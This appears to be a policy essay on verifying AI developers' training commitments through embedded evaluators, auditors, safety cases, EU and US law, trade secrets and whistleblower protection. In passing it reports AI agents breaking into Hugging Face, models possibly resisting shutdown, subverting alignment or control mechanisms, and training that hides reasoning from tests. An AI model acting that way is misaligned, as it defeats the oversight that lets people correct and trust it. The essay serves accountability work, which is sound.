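| Tester with the public model | No | No | Only if the developer releases them | No | Almost any omission that doesn't make the model clearly more capable |
| Auditor given documents | Yes, as the developer wrote it | Extracts at most | Usually not | Written answers | Anything missing from both the inventory and the supporting documents |
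| Embedded evaluator | Yes, with code to compare it against | Yes, within the agreed scope | Can usually query saved versions | Yes, but perhaps only approved staff | Short jobs, or earlier models outside the scope |
| Regulator with legal powers | If the law lets it demand one | If the law lets it demand them | If the law lets it demand access | Depends on the law | Records it doesn't know to ask for or can't interpret |

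### Testers and readers of documents

Anyone can test a public model for as long as they like, but testers who want to report before the release usually have to hurry. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

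More time with a model would not show a tester how it was trained. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research argues that only training data and logs can show whether a developer trained a model to do well on tests of whether it resists being shut down.

An auditor who receives documents can ask directly about the model's training history. METR did this for its August 2025 report on GPT-5, which it lists as a partnership with OpenAI in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR's tests could have misled it if, for example, training had made the model's written reasoning less informative, so it asked OpenAI for written assurances on points METR could not test. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before METR published it.

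An auditor of a no-agency-training commitment could use the same method with narrower questions, asking whether any RL environment sent the model anything before the episode ended, whether any fine-tuning file contained tool output, and which weights training started from. Precise questions leave less room for answers that are technically true but misleading, and a signed answer makes somebody responsible for it. But the answer is only as reliable as the search behind it. OpenAI later scanned old runs and found that some of its graders had read chains of thought it had meant to keep from them.

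Documents are more useful when the auditor can compare them with other evidence. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had the public report, a private version and a large amount of non-public data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An auditor with only the public report would have had much less basis for the second judgement.

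### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company, led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. They would have access "comparable to an employee's", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, so they could watch models in training, follow the decisions about them and speak directly to staff. One stated purpose is to verify that Anthropic is keeping its safety commitments, which could include a commitment about agency if it made one.

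Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least US$1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). In a post quoted by CNBC (2026), Anthropic conceded that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

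In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools much like those its own risk assessment teams use. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may describe the kind of information removed and say whether it agrees with the redaction. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

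These terms belong to the highest of three tiers. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. In mid-October METR was the only organisation in the top tier, although Anthropic had described Accenture's future access in similar terms a month earlier.

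With METR's access, an evaluator could check the inventory against the code repositories and ask the engineers who built each environment what it was for. This is the only one of the four positions that would let an outsider do both routinely, without waiting for a legal dispute.

Six people still can't read everything a frontier developer produces. METR and Redwood Research had a similar problem when they investigated the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had six days on site and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, as saying that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or "missing key details". Such a review may miss an omitted training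 environment.

### OpenAI's narrower terms

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that his company would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations can receive saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

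Apollo Research's part is the closest existing parallel to an audit of this commitment. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to align or control them or their successors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), their work includes examining whether training gives models an incentive to do this. OpenAI states the claim as "Training did not incentivize subversion," which, like a promise not to train for agency, is a negative claim about a model's history.

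According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will be able to use relevant code and datasets, see records of RL runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and query models saved partway through training. Those are most of the records an auditor would want for finding interactive episodes.

Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. The working definition covers a model's ancestors, but an auditor with terms like these might never see an ancestor trained before the agreed period.

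Apollo can't publish information from interviews with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Under these terms, if an engineer told an evaluator about an environment missing from the inventory and the evaluator couldn't find its code, the public might learn only that the company had declined to confirm something.

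METR will look at misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date. Within that run, it can sample training episodes and saved versions of the model, and it sets its own priorities. This access would be good for catching heavy agentic training, but the hundred transcripts that Kimi-Dev needed could be in a small fine-tuning job outside that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests after pretraining, and Mother Jones reports that Transluce has access only to models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

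Critics say none of this is the employee-like access that Altman promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but worries that they are a step back from the pledge. He points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI's announcement connects them to the White House Accord and doesn't mention what Altman said in September. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says longer embedded assessments will follow.

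### Independence

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter that set three minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what it finds.

Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group to sell AI to companies, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's Claude models (Anthropic, 2025). An unfavourable audit could therefore damage a much larger business relationship. Anthropic's direct funding does not by itself break the condition on payment, since nobody has suggested that the money depends on the results.

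METR takes no payment from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questions its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has also acknowledged that it depends on companies for access to unreleased models and free use of their products, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

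Pooled funding would end the evaluator's dependence on one client's money, but the developer could still control access by deciding whom to invite back. Andrew Freedman, who leads the policy non-profit Fathom, thinks evaluators who rely on AI companies for revenue might start "rubber-stamping stuff" unless government oversees them. He proposes that governments license evaluators. Licensing makes evaluators answerable to someone other than the developer, but it requires officials who can tell a good audit from a bad one.

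### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Its main claim rests on narrower claims, each supported by evidence. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026, and says its new outside assessments complement its safety cases.

The format could be used for a claim about what a developer left out of training. The main claim would be that the developer kept the commitment as the working definition states it. The supporting claims would be that the inventory lists every environment, that none of those environments is interactive, that the fine-tuning data contains no agent transcripts, and that the released weights came from the documented training. An evaluator could challenge each claim separately. The claim that the inventory is complete would be the hardest to support, and the argument fails without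 it.

Apollo Research already recommends something similar for subversion. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence, starting with the claim about incentives in training. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's stated claims and publish the results.

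Safety cases usually argue that a risk is low, and that conclusion can hold despite a small mistake. Redwood Research could judge OpenAI's grading error in that way, but even a small breach would break a commitment not to train a model for autonomous agency. A developer using a safety case to show that it kept this commitment would have to separate that claim from any argument that a breach was harmless, so that readers don't confuse the two.

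Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it may be too early to talk about verification and auditing, because companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. This objection has less force here. Although there is no settled way to measure whether training made a model likely to seize control, an auditor can read the code to check whether an environment replied to the model before the episode ended.

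### What the law requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring the records an auditor would need. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers the training process, its methods and main design choices, what the model is designed to optimise, and the type and origin of the training data. The EU's AI Office can ask for it, but the public gets only a summary of the content used for training.

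The Act does not mention RL environments. An environment is arguably part of the training method, and its episodes are arguably training data. But a developer might claim to meet the requirement with a paragraph stating that it used RL on mathematics, programming and science, and an auditor could learn almost nothing from that.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and further information, evaluate a model itself, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Supplying incomplete information in response to a formal request is one of the grounds for a fine, so if the Commission formally requested an inventory, it could fine a developer for leaving out an environment. The Act gives the Commission these powers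 to enforce legal duties, not voluntary promises.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and reports on new models, and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. It doesn't require an environment inventory, and developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish. It bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. A developer that wrote the no-agency-training commitment into its framework would therefore face some legal risk if it broke that commitment and denied doing so. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would probably protect a developer that made a false declaration by mistake.

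New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual outside audits from 2028. If auditors measure each developer against its own safety rules, the audits would cover agentic training only where those rules include it. None of these state laws appears to require developers to disclose their RL environments to the public or to a regulator.

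Governments are also starting to build a system for licensing evaluators. In September 2026, California's governor signed one bill setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and another creating a state registry of AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, includes a similar scheme. CNBC reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the California bills. Such laws could determine who is qualified to inspect an inventory, but somebody would still have to require the developer to produce one.

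Governments can also get information through the courts. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records and make its staff testify, which an evaluator can't do. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, are slow, and cover only what is relevant to the dispute.

### Trade secrets

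A complete inventory would be valuable to a competitor because it would show which skills a developer trained, how it scored them and how much effort it gave to each. A company that trained its model only to reason would also worry about revealing its mathematics environments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names compute and training information as examples of material too commercially sensitive to publish.

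The usual remedy is to let an evaluator read everything in confidence and publish only conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows a drawback of this approach. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. The assessment began before the October arrangement for embedded evaluators, and its terms let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public.

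In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them on safety as well as business grounds, saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The argument is plausible, but it would justify withholding almost any detail about effective training, including details that might show a promise to be false.

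METR partly made up for the limits on what it could disclose by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. An auditor of a no-agency-training commitment could disclose more, since the central finding can be reported without describing how any environment works. The auditor could publish the number of environments inspected, the number found to be interactive, the dates covered and the records that the developer withheld. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, but they could see how much the audit covered.

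The developer could also publish a hash of the inventory on the day it signs the declaration, so that a court or regulator could later confirm that nobody had edited the list. But the hash would not show whether the developer had left an environment out. Confidential computing might eventually let an agreed program scan the environments without anyone reading them, but the program could also miss an environment if the developer chooses which ones it scans.

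### Staff who know what is missing

Engineers may remember an environment that appears in no record, so they are some of the best witnesses to whether a declaration is complete, provided they can speak safely.

In 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to mention that the agreement existed, as TIME recounts. Altman later said that in May 2024 OpenAI had removed the clauses on silence and on taking back stock options (The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*). In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a call to protect staff who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that about half of the signatories stayed anonymous.

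A newer dispute concerns outside evaluators. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Wang said the stated reasons didn't hold up. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any intellectual property. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she still had access from earlier work and had tried to get it removed.

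OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once. It also says the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides, and the public evidence doesn't settle which is right. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. That has not happened. METR was among the four organisations in the November agreements.

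The dismissals could still discourage other witnesses, whether or not they were justified. In an open letter, the three researchers said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. An engineer probably won't tell an auditor about an unlisted environment if they aren't sure whether doing so counts as mishandling information.

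SB 53 may not protect an engineer who reports an undeclared training environment. The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out engineers who build environments. It covers reports of a serious danger from catastrophic risk or of a violation of the law itself. An undeclared environment for booking flights might be neither, even though it would make the declaration false.

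Legislators could extend the protection to anyone who reports a false statement about training. Developers would object, with some reason, that an employee could then give real secrets to a journalist or a rival and claim to be exposing a false declaration. A narrower rule would protect only reports to a licensed auditor or regulator bound to keep them confidential. The developer would have to state in writing what staff may tell that auditor, so that the rule is clear before anyone speaks or is dismissed. This wouldn't help an employee who distrusted the auditor, which is another reason to keep auditors financially independent of the developer.
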